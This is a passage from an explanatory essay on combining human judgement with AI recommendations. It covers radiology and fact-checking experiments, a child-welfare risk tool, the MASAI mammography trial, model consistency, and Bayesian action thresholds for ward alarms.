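The break-even calculation suggests one reason for the difference. A person who is better than the machine loses nothing by keeping her own answer by default, and she gains whenever she defers wisely. If the machine is better, the same habit makes her miss correct answers that the machine would have given her. Vaccaro and colleagues propose another reason, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

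One experiment used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In some dermatology experiments, doctors with good AI support have also outperformed both doctors alone and AI alone.

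The effect also differed between tasks. Combining people with AI lowered performance when they had to choose among fixed options (−0.27), which is what most operators who receive recommendations do. The estimate for creating something, such as a text or an image, was positive (+0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

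The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Giving the person and the AI different parts of the task was also associated with larger gains over people alone, and with better results relative to the better of the two. These last findings are exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

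Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether adding people improved on the AI alone. An evaluation that only compares staff with and without a new tool has the same limitation, so a buyer deciding whether to keep a human reviewer should ask for results for the machine working alone.

### Why radiologists did not gain

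Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for the cause of such losses in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first draft 2023). They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probability for each abnormality, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was trained only on X-rays and had no access to the history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

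The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, they moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took slightly longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided readings with the AI's output would have outperformed 86 per cent of them.

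The average concealed gains and losses. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and made them worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using a model that in simplified form is:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds before)

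The odds of an abnormality are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence from the AI that adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists had a *d* of 0.88 and a *b* of 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. This mistake alone would have wasted part of the AI's benefit without making anyone's decisions worse.

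The harm came from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 50 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent, it seems to be further evidence for the abnormality, because it is well above 10 per cent. With the weights in the model, she would raise her estimate to about 59 per cent. But the AI analysed the same shadow, and once she allows for that, its 30 per cent could well be a reason to lower her estimate.

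In the 22.5 per cent of readings where double counting pointed radiologists in the wrong direction, their accuracy fell when they saw the AI's output. Their accuracy rose in another 25 per cent, where double counting pointed them in the right direction and did not exaggerate the evidence. It fell slightly in the rest, about half of all readings, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues tested and rejected an apparently simpler explanation, that radiologists were afraid of being sued. Such fear could make them willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's output but not to lower one, yet they did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference.

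The experiment leaves open whether radiologists could learn to use such a tool. They saw 50 examples of its output beforehand but did not have months of practice or a chance to learn from their mistakes, and 48 per cent of them still improved when they used it. The algorithm dates from 2019, and a newer one would probably be more accurate. That would make using it well more valuable and also raise the standard that a reviewer has to meet.

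### Staff who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of a reviewer comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call workers decide whether to investigate a report that a child may be at risk. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child at very high risk of being removed from home, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigation.

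A technical fault sometimes made the tool calculate scores from wrong inputs, such as a family's history recorded as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases the tool marked as needing approval to close, but only 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake.

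They were much better at recognising scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The later investigations supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

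These workers could tell good scores from bad ones well enough to be useful in real, serious decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this partly to the workers' access to the call and to the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they had the authority to disagree with it. The radiologists, by contrast, looked at the same image as the AI.

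The study does not test whether the workers would have done better than a tool that worked correctly. It measures error against the score the tool should have produced, which is only a prediction about the child. Most of the wrongly marked cases still went to investigation, so the workers reduced the effect of the fault at the top of the scale but did not remove it.

### Giving some cases to the machine and others to people

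An organisation can divide its cases, letting the machine decide those it predicts with high confidence and giving the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement for their X-rays would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's output. Even when they weighted missed diagnoses very heavily, the arrangement involved radiologists in only about half the cases. Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles in radiology, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

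The radiology arrangement was only a calculation, but Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the idea directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They paid members of the public to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, with or without seeing estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, of the probability that each was true. In the split arrangements, the AI decided alone when it was fairly sure a statement was true or false, and people judged the rest.

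| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Splitting the statements between people and the AI gave the best results, and showing people the AI's probability for their share made little difference. People helped most where the AI was unsure. When it was confident, they overruled it too often, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. The radiologists had instead underrated the AI.

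An August 2026 revision of the study estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with access to the web. The AI alone would be right about 86.4 per cent of the statements. The best split would still give people 14 per cent of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7 per cent. Having a person make the final decision on every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0 per cent, which is 34 more errors per thousand than the AI alone would make. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

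The MASAI trial, which involved 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, split the work more cautiously. The programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In one group of the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which led the trial. The score therefore determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, but the AI never cleared a woman on its own.

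The news service ecancer reported early results showing 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists and 29 per cent more cancers detected, with no increase in false positives. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, gives the final results, which cover interval cancers, those found between screening rounds after a clear result. Women in the AI group had 12 per cent fewer of them. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new method was no worse than the old one, and Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes the numbers in the two groups as comparable. The 12 per cent is therefore better evidence that the method is safe than that it prevents interval cancers. According to the medical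 reference service epocrates, standard reading caught 73.8 per cent of cancers and the AI-supported method caught significantly more, while both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can reserve its second reader for the riskiest cases without loss. It cannot separate the benefit of the scores from that of the marks on the images. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI for low-risk mammograms.

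### Reasons for keeping a person that accuracy does not capture

**Accountability.** When a decision harms someone, a named person should have to answer for it. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but not necessarily to have one approve every case. Critics of oversight rules often object that a nurse with no time to read what she approves can be blamed for a decision she did not really make. The manager who chose the machine, decided which cases it would handle and checks its results has more control over the outcome and can better answer for it. If an organisation still wants a person to decide each case, it should measure how many errors that adds. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 34 more errors per thousand.

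**Acceptance.** People may not want a machine to make decisions about them. The radiologist Nina Kottler told Radiology Today that patients do not want AI systems to provide their care autonomously. This is one doctor's view, and a hospital could test it by asking its patients. Patients who object might accept something like the Swedish arrangement, in which a radiologist reads every mammogram but two rarely read the same one.

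**Effort.** People may work harder when the decision is theirs. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that an organisation that needs someone to investigate carefully may do better to give that person the final say, and even to invest less in making its AI reliable. The fact-checking experiment partly tests this idea. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. Seeing the AI's probabilities therefore reduced effort, but made people's own judgements only slightly less accurate.

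**Rare and unforeseen cases.** A machine's test results come from cases like those it has already handled, so they may be a poor guide to its performance on an unusual one. Rarity alone is a weaker reason to include a person than it used to be. Agarwal, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail*, found that an algorithm trained on chest X-rays without specific disease labels could match people even on uncommon diseases. Unexpected faults are a stronger reason, and the Allegheny workers show that staff with their own source of information can limit the damage.

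How much this protection is worth depends on how often faults occur. Suppose a reviewer normally lowers the machine's correct answers from 900 to 890 per thousand, but raises them from 600 to 750 per thousand during a fault. Reviewing every case then increases the total number of correct answers only if faults affect more than about one case in sixteen, though it could be worthwhile at a lower rate if errors during a fault are especially harmful.

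Checking a random sample is often cheaper. Each week, staff could judge 100 cases without seeing the machine's answers. The doctor and machine from the first example would normally disagree on about 22 of them. If a fault cut the machine's accuracy to 60 per cent and its errors were unrelated to the doctor's, they would disagree on about 44, far too many to be explained by chance. The Allegheny workers corrected many individual scores but apparently did not realise that the tool itself was faulty. A weekly count of disagreements might have revealed the fault.

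## Working out how much reliance is right

An organisation that keeps a person in the decision has to work out when that person should follow the machine. The answer depends on how reliable the machine is for the kind of case at hand, how much harm each kind of error does, and what information the person has that the machine lacks. Accuracy alone can be a poor guide. For example, a nurse may be right to respond to every alarm on her ward even though two in three are false.

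### Reliability for each kind of case

An operator needs to know how reliable a machine is for each kind of case, because a good average can hide the kinds that the machine often gets wrong. She also needs to know whether it is consistent, because one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, these five models' average fell to 86 per cent.

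Any imperfect machine would do worse on the stricter test. A machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, with random errors, will get 16 answers in a row right only 85 per cent of the time. Short trials are also unreliable, because a machine that is wrong one time in ten has about a one-in-three chance of getting ten answers in a row right. It takes about 30 correct answers in a row to make an error rate of one in ten implausible, and about 300 to do the same for one in a hundred.

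Asking the same question again is only a partial check. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and repetition would not expose those errors. A model that answers one question correctly may also fail on a close variant. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it usually failed on one and solved the other three every time.

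Reliability also varied with the kind of task and the reasoning setting. At a high setting, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right on 97.5 per cent of the groups about mathematics and symbols, but on only 69.9 per cent of those about images. At a low setting, which makes the model reason less before it answers, the figures were 55.1 and 66.8 per cent. An operator who had learned at the high setting to trust the model more on mathematics than on images would be wrong to do so at the low setting.

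Operators need these figures because the cases they find hard may not be the ones the machine gets wrong. People were least accurate on the mathematical questions and most accurate on the visual ones, while the models showed the reverse order. An operator who checks the machine most carefully on the cases she finds hard may therefore be checking the wrong ones. Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than an office would see in ordinary use. An organisation has to measure reliability on its own cases, with separate figures for each kind.

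### When two models agree

An operator who doubts one model may ask another. How much weight to give their agreement depends on how often they are wrong on the same cases. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 cases and wrong on about 4, so they will be right in 94 per cent of the cases where they agree. If they are both wrong on 12 cases, that figure falls to 86 per cent. If they always fail on the same cases, agreement adds nothing, because they are still right only 80 per cent of the time.

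AI models share errors, even when different companies build them. In one of the groups that Kelly and colleagues tested, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a question about spatial relationships. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, while the other three variants together accounted for 11. An operator who asked several of those models the difficult variant could have received much the same mistake from each.

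In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to agreement in a quiz tournament. Nine teams of experienced players each worked with two AI systems at a time. Each team agreed on an answer, saw both systems' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent, which was better than either the players or the AI systems achieved alone.

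When a team started with a wrong answer and a correct AI answer was available, the team usually switched to it. But if one of the two AI systems had agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Teams gave up correct answers in 1.7 per cent of cases overall, but in over 10 per cent of cases where both systems agreed on a wrong one.

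The 64.5 per cent covers only cases in which the team was wrong, so it does not show that siding with the system that agreed was a bad choice. Judging that would also require knowing how often teams in the same position were right. Agreement between the two systems was a good guide in this tournament. By the researchers' coding of the recordings, every revision that teams made because the systems agreed was correct. But it would be a mistake to assume that a second model is fully independent of the first. An organisation can check by counting how often both models give the same wrong answer on past cases.

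### The action threshold on a hospital ward

Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are deteriorating, meaning their condition is getting dangerously worse. This is realistic, since *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* reports that up to 5 per cent of hospital patients deteriorate. An alarm sounds for 90 per cent of the deteriorating patients (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90 per cent of the stable ones (its specificity).

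| | Deteriorating | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| **Silence** | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or 32 per cent, because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to 1. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since 5 of the 860 patients without one, or 0.6 per cent, are deteriorating.

Whether a 32 per cent chance justifies a check depends on the costs. Suppose that failing to check a deteriorating patient does ten times as much harm as checking a stable one. Count a needless check as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 10, and let *p* be the probability that a particular patient is deteriorating. Then:

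- checking her does an expected harm of 1 × (1 − *p*), because the check is needless if she is stable;
- not checking her does an expected harm of 10 × *p*.

Checking is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This probability is the action threshold, above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. If a miss is *r* times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1).

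After an alarm, the probability is 32 per cent, well above the threshold, so every alarm is worth checking unless the nurse has other evidence. Without an alarm it is 0.6 per cent, so she can normally leave those patients alone. This policy leads to 95 needless checks and 5 misses, for a total harm of 145 units. Checking nobody would cause 500 units of harm, and checking everybody would cause 950.

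The ten-to-one ratio is a value judgement, and staff may find it easier to work it out from the level of risk at which they would act than to state it directly. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A ward manager could ask experienced nurses how high a patient's risk would have to be for them to want to check. An answer of about 9 per cent would imply a ratio of ten to one.

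A miss should be weighted only by the harm that a check could have prevented. If a prompt check would spare the patient harm only half the time, the ratio falls from ten to five and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

### Adding the nurse's own evidence

A nurse who goes to the bedside learns things that the alarm may not take into account, such as whether the patient is confused or short of breath. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine this evidence with the alarm. It is easiest to use with odds, which here are the number of deteriorating patients divided by the number of stable ones:

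odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in a deteriorating patient than in a stable one. The rule takes this simple form if the nurse's evidence is independent of whether the alarm sounded, both among deteriorating patients and among stable ones.

A threshold of 1/11 equals odds of 1 to 10, or 0.1. After an alarm, the odds are 45 to 95, or about 0.47. To bring them down to 0.1, she needs evidence that is at least 4.7 times more likely in a stable patient than in a deteriorating one. After silence, the odds are 5 to 855. To bring them up to 0.1, she needs evidence that is at least 17 times more likely in a deteriorating patient than in a stable one.

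Suppose that 60 per cent of stable patients, but only 10 per cent of deteriorating ones, are sitting up and chatting normally. This behaviour is then six times as likely in a stable patient. If the alarm sounds for a patient who is sitting up and chatting, her probability of deterioration falls from 32 to about 7 per cent, and the nurse can dismiss the alarm. Now suppose that sudden confusion occurs in 20 per cent of deteriorating patients and 1 per cent of stable ones, so it is 20 times as likely in a deteriorating patient. If the alarm is silent but the patient is suddenly confused, her probability of deterioration rises from 0.6 to about 10 per cent, and the nurse should check her.

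Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the general formula. In the ward's terms, a nurse should act if the likelihood ratio of her own evidence is greater than

(cost of a needless check ÷ cost of a miss) × (stable patients ÷ deteriorating patients),

where she counts only patients for whom the alarm did the same thing. This gives 1/10 × 95/45, or 0.21, after an alarm, and 1/10 × 855/5, or 17, after silence. Without any alarm system the figure would be 1/10 × 950/50, or 1.9. She should therefore demand less evidence of deterioration when the alarm sounds and more when it is silent.

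The cutoff after silence is 81 times the cutoff after an alarm. This ratio depends only on the quality of the alarm, not on the costs, the number of deteriorating patients or the nurse's skill. If the alarm sounded equally often for stable and deteriorating patients, the two cutoffs would be equal and she should ignore it, whereas she should always follow a perfect alarm, regardless of her own evidence.

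The nurse may also find out why the alarm sounded. If it was triggered only by a low oxygen reading and she finds that the sensor has slipped off, the alarm is no longer evidence about the patient's condition. The patient's probability returns to about 5 per cent, which is below the threshold.

### How costs, base rates and the alarm change the answer

The table below changes one feature of the ward at a time. Its last two columns show how strong the nurse's own evidence must be for her to go against the alarm or against its silence.

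| Ward | Alarms that are right | To dismiss an alarm, evidence must favour "stable" by | To act against silence, evidence must favour "deteriorating" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 32% | 4.7 times | 17 times |
| 200 deteriorating per 1,000 | 69% | 22.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 20 deteriorating per 1,000 | 16% | 1.8 times | 44 times |
| 10 deteriorating per 1,000 | 8% | None needed | 89 times |
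| A miss costs 50 needless checks | 32% | 24 times | 3.4 times |
| A miss costs 2 needless checks | 32% | None needed | 86 times |

How far a nurse should rely on an alarm depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of patients who are deteriorating. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* gives a figure of about 2 per cent for US hospital admissions. At that rate, only 16 per cent of alarms are right, but each one still deserves a check. If the base rate is below about 1.1 per cent, an alarm alone doesn't justify a check, and the nurse needs supporting evidence of her own. A hospital that moves an alarm from a high-risk ward to a low-risk one may therefore need to tell nurses to respond differently, even if the alarm's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

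A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a needless check can be enough to choose a default. On the original ward, checking patients after an alarm and leaving them alone otherwise is the best default whenever a miss is between about 2 and 171 times as bad as a needless check. Staff who disagree about whether the ratio is five or a hundred can still agree on that default, though they would disagree about how much evidence it takes to depart from it.

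The calculation can also compare alarms. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review, describes one sepsis model with a sensitivity of 26 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and another with 90 and 64 per cent. If both performed that way on a ward where 50 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the first would produce 19 false alarms and 37 misses, and the second 342 false alarms and 5 misses. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm and each miss as ten, the totals would be almost identical, at 389 and 392 units. The second model would be much better if a miss counted as 20 units, and the first would be much better if it counted as five.

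Hospitals also have to consider whether staff have time to answer the alarms. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* describes a Korean hospital's study that considered the number of alarms per 100 patient-days when choosing the alarm's threshold. The alarm had a sensitivity of about 59 per cent and a specificity above 95 per cent. If the alarm on the ward in the earlier example had those figures, its silence would be much less reassuring. The nurse should act despite the silence on evidence only about 4.4 times as likely in a deteriorating patient as in one who is not, instead of 17 times. A hospital that makes an alarm sound less often to save staff time should therefore tell its nurses that silence is now weaker evidence that a patient is not deteriorating.

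An average for the whole ward can hide the same problem. Suppose the alarm depends heavily on heart rate, and 200 of the 1,000 patients take a drug that slows the heart. The alarm catches 6 of the 10 deteriorating patients who take the drug and 39 of the 40 who don't, so its overall sensitivity is still 90 per cent. Suppose also that a tenth of the stable patients in each group have false alarms. When the alarm is silent, the nurse should act on a patient who takes the drug if the other evidence is at least 4.3 times as likely in a deteriorating patient as in a stable one. For the other patients, the threshold is 68 times. A nurse who used the ward-wide figure of 17 for everyone would act too rarely on patients who take the drug and too often on the rest.

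### Following alarms and trusting silence

Engineers have studied these decisions with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people and machines pick out a signal from misleading noise. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used it to treat an automatic alarm and the person monitoring it as one system. The theory separates discrimination, which is how well a detector can tell signal from noise, from how much evidence the detector requires before responding. Telling a nurse to trust an alarm more or less changes only how much evidence the nurse requires.

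Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls following an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance", a narrower sense of that word than usual. How readily a nurse follows alarms should depend on how often they are right, and how far she trusts silence should depend on how often silence is right.

The reliability of a system's alarms and the reliability of its silence can change almost independently. If engineers halved the ward alarm's misses without changing its false alarms, the proportion of patients without an alarm who were deteriorating would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent, but the proportion of alarms that were right would rise only from 32 to 33 per cent. If they instead halved the false alarms, 49 per cent of alarms would be right, but the proportion of patients without an alarm who were deteriorating would barely fall. A nurse should respond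 to the first change mainly by trusting silence more, and to the second mainly by being slower to dismiss alarms.

People do not fully separate their trust in an alarm from their trust in its silence. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Some had a perfect alarm. Others had an alarm that caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The experimenters told them which kind of error to expect, so they had good reason to look at the gauge only when the alarm sounded. Yet they steered worse during silence than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Another group had an alarm that missed faults, and those errors seemed to affect only their trust in silence.

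That experiment used extreme alarms, each making only one type of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, tested cues that made both types. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The students rightly followed red cues about equally whether green cues were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. But when red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time, the students gave no weight to green cues, even though these were right 90 per cent of the time.

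The reason is unclear. One proposed explanation, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, seems to fit this experiment poorly, because both cues were visible and students learned after every image whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat, so they stop trusting an all-clear as soon as the machine seems at all unreliable.

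The ward calculation counts only one needless check for each false alarm, but false alarms may also lead nurses to keep checking patients whose alarms haven't sounded. Those extra checks would take up some of the time the alarm was supposed to save, so the hospital should count them when it decides how many false alarms to accept.

### How far people fall short of the best use

The most that a person and an alarm can achieve together is often only slightly better than the better of the two. Meyer and Kuchar calculated this ceiling for a person who combines her own evidence with a yes-or-no aid perfectly. If both states are equally common and both errors equally costly, their results translate roughly into these percentages of correct decisions:

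| Person alone | Aid alone | Best possible together |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 60% | 71% |
| 69% | 69% | 74% |
| 69% | 84% | 85% |

Combining a person's judgment with an aid's brings the largest gain when the two are about equally good. When one is much better, even a modest error in how much weight the person gives the aid can cancel the gain. Meyer and Kuchar conclude from earlier experiments that people tend to give poor aids too much weight and good ones too little.

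Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people fall short of making the best use of a good aid. In three experiments, students judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, sometimes with advice from an aid. They knew that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was correct. They were right about 84 per cent of the time on their own and about 90 per cent with the aid, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Perfect use of the aid would have made them right about 95 per cent of the time.

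The students correctly required less evidence for "orange" when the aid indicated orange and more when it indicated blue, but they shifted their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have. Neither awarding points for correct answers nor showing a rating of the strength of the aid's evidence made a clear difference.

Suppose a nurse on the example ward shifted her cutoffs only half as far as she should. She would dismiss an alarm on evidence 1.6 times as likely in a stable patient as in a deteriorating one, when she should require 4.7 times, and would miss deteriorating patients whom the alarm had correctly flagged. When the alarm was silent, she would act on evidence 5.7 times as likely in a deteriorating patient, when she should require 17 times, and would spend time checking stable patients.

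Better aids do not solve this problem by themselves. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85 or 96 per cent reliable improved people's discrimination, while one that was 60 per cent reliable did not. But in *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the best possible when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People relied on better aids too little to get their full benefit. An organisation that upgrades its machine but leaves the final say with its staff should therefore expect only part of the improvement.

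Most of this evidence comes from short laboratory sessions in which ordinary people did simple visual tasks. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found similarly inefficient use of an aid in a task from professional work, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. None of these experiments shows how large the shortfall would be among nurses who had used the same alarm for years, but they give good reason to measure it and not to plan as if staff will use an aid perfectly.

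### What the calculation assumes

The figures of 4.7 and 17 assume that the nurse's evidence is independent of the alarm's. If the alarm sounded because of a fast pulse and she then takes the patient's pulse, she learns little new. Treating the pulse as fresh evidence would repeat the mistake of the radiologists who counted the same shadow on an X-ray twice. The calculation is safest for evidence that the alarm cannot use, such as the patient's manner or something a relative has said.

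It also treats each patient as one case with one alarm decision. Real alarms reassess patients repeatedly, which can change the answer. Suppose the alarm assesses each of the 1,000 patients every six hours for four days, and each of the 50 deteriorating patients is deteriorating at only one of those 16 assessments. If its sensitivity and specificity are 90 per cent for each assessment, it will produce 45 true alarms and 1,595 false ones. Fewer than 3 per cent of alarms would then be right, and if missing a deterioration is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary check, no alarm would justify a check without other evidence. Before using a published sensitivity or specificity, a hospital needs to find out whether it refers to patients or to assessments.

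The calculation treats every needless check as equally bad, although a check is worse when it takes a nurse away from another patient whose alarm is sounding. It also assumes that the nurse and the hospital weigh misses and needless checks the same way. If managers blame her for every miss but never notice needless checks, she has good reason to check more patients than the hospital would want, and if they complain only about wasted time, she has reason to check fewer.

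Finally, someone has to know which patients were really deteriorating. This can be difficult even on a ward, because a nurse who responds to a true alarm may prevent the collapse that would have proved it right, and the hospital may then record the alarm as false. The hospital can reduce the problem by recording what the nurse found and did, as well as what happened to the patient. For some other recommendations, nobody can establish the right answer even afterwards, so there are no reliable numbers for the table.

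## Setting the balance when no answer is known to be correct

We can tell that an operator over-relies on a machine only if we know which recommendations she should have rejected. After an alarm on a ward, the hospital can usually find out whether the patient was deteriorating. But suppose the hospital can afford one more nurse, and a planning system recommends the children's ward over the emergency department. Both choices are reasonable. If the managers follow the recommendation, a year later they will know how the children's ward did with the extra nurse, but not how the emergency department would have done. Even if they knew both, they might disagree about how to weigh a shorter wait against a safer night shift.

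Decisions like this are judgement calls, because the evidence supports more than one defensible answer and the choice depends on the assumptions and priorities of whoever makes it. Nobody can count how many wrong recommendations the managers followed, and the managers cannot calculate a threshold for acting without a probability and an agreed measure of how bad each error would be.

### Small worlds and large worlds

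Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to decisions it does not fit. They start from a distinction in decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the decision maker can list her options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. She may know the probabilities, as in a lottery, or be able to learn them, as with a new alarm whose error rate the hospital has yet to measure. In a *large-world* problem, she cannot complete the list, even with more research. Leonard Savage, whose work is the basis of modern expected-utility theory, called it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to such problems.

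Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's accuracy about distance, but that doesn't settle whether she decided well. She had to choose between taking either path, waiting for the fog to clear and turning back, which was a large-world question, and the tool's recommendation addressed only the small-world question of which path was shorter.

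Calibration requires a way to tell which outputs are correct. It also requires the goals, the options and the standard of correctness to stay fixed, although using a machine can change what its user wants. Benk and Sokol complain that experimenters often get around these requirements by simplifying a large-world problem until it has a right answer, and so study a different problem.

They distinguish three levels of decision. The hospital's managers face all of them:

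- **Which option is best?** The managers choose between the children's ward and the emergency department.
- **How should they choose?** They could follow the planning system, apply a rule such as sending the nurse wherever patients wait longest, or take a small step and try her in each place for three months.
- **What is the decision about?** They have to settle whether waiting times, safety or staff turnover matters most, and whether a nurse is the best use of the money.

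Following a machine is a form of delegation, which is only one of several strategies at the second level. Calibrated trust helps the managers judge whether the planning system is trustworthy enough to follow, but they could judge this perfectly and still have chosen the wrong goal.

One reply is that calibration only needs a better formalisation. Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed one that uses statistical decision theory to compare people with an ideal reasoner who knows the value of every outcome and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Hullman and colleagues (2025) found that experiments on AI advice often leave the decision problem underspecified. They suggested treating studies without such a framework as mainly descriptive, meaning that researchers can use them to report what people did but not to judge rigorously whether they did it well. Benk and Sokol answer that the formal method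 works only after someone has settled the options and their values, which is the hard part of a large-world problem. They say Hullman's standard would rule out the settings that interest researchers most.

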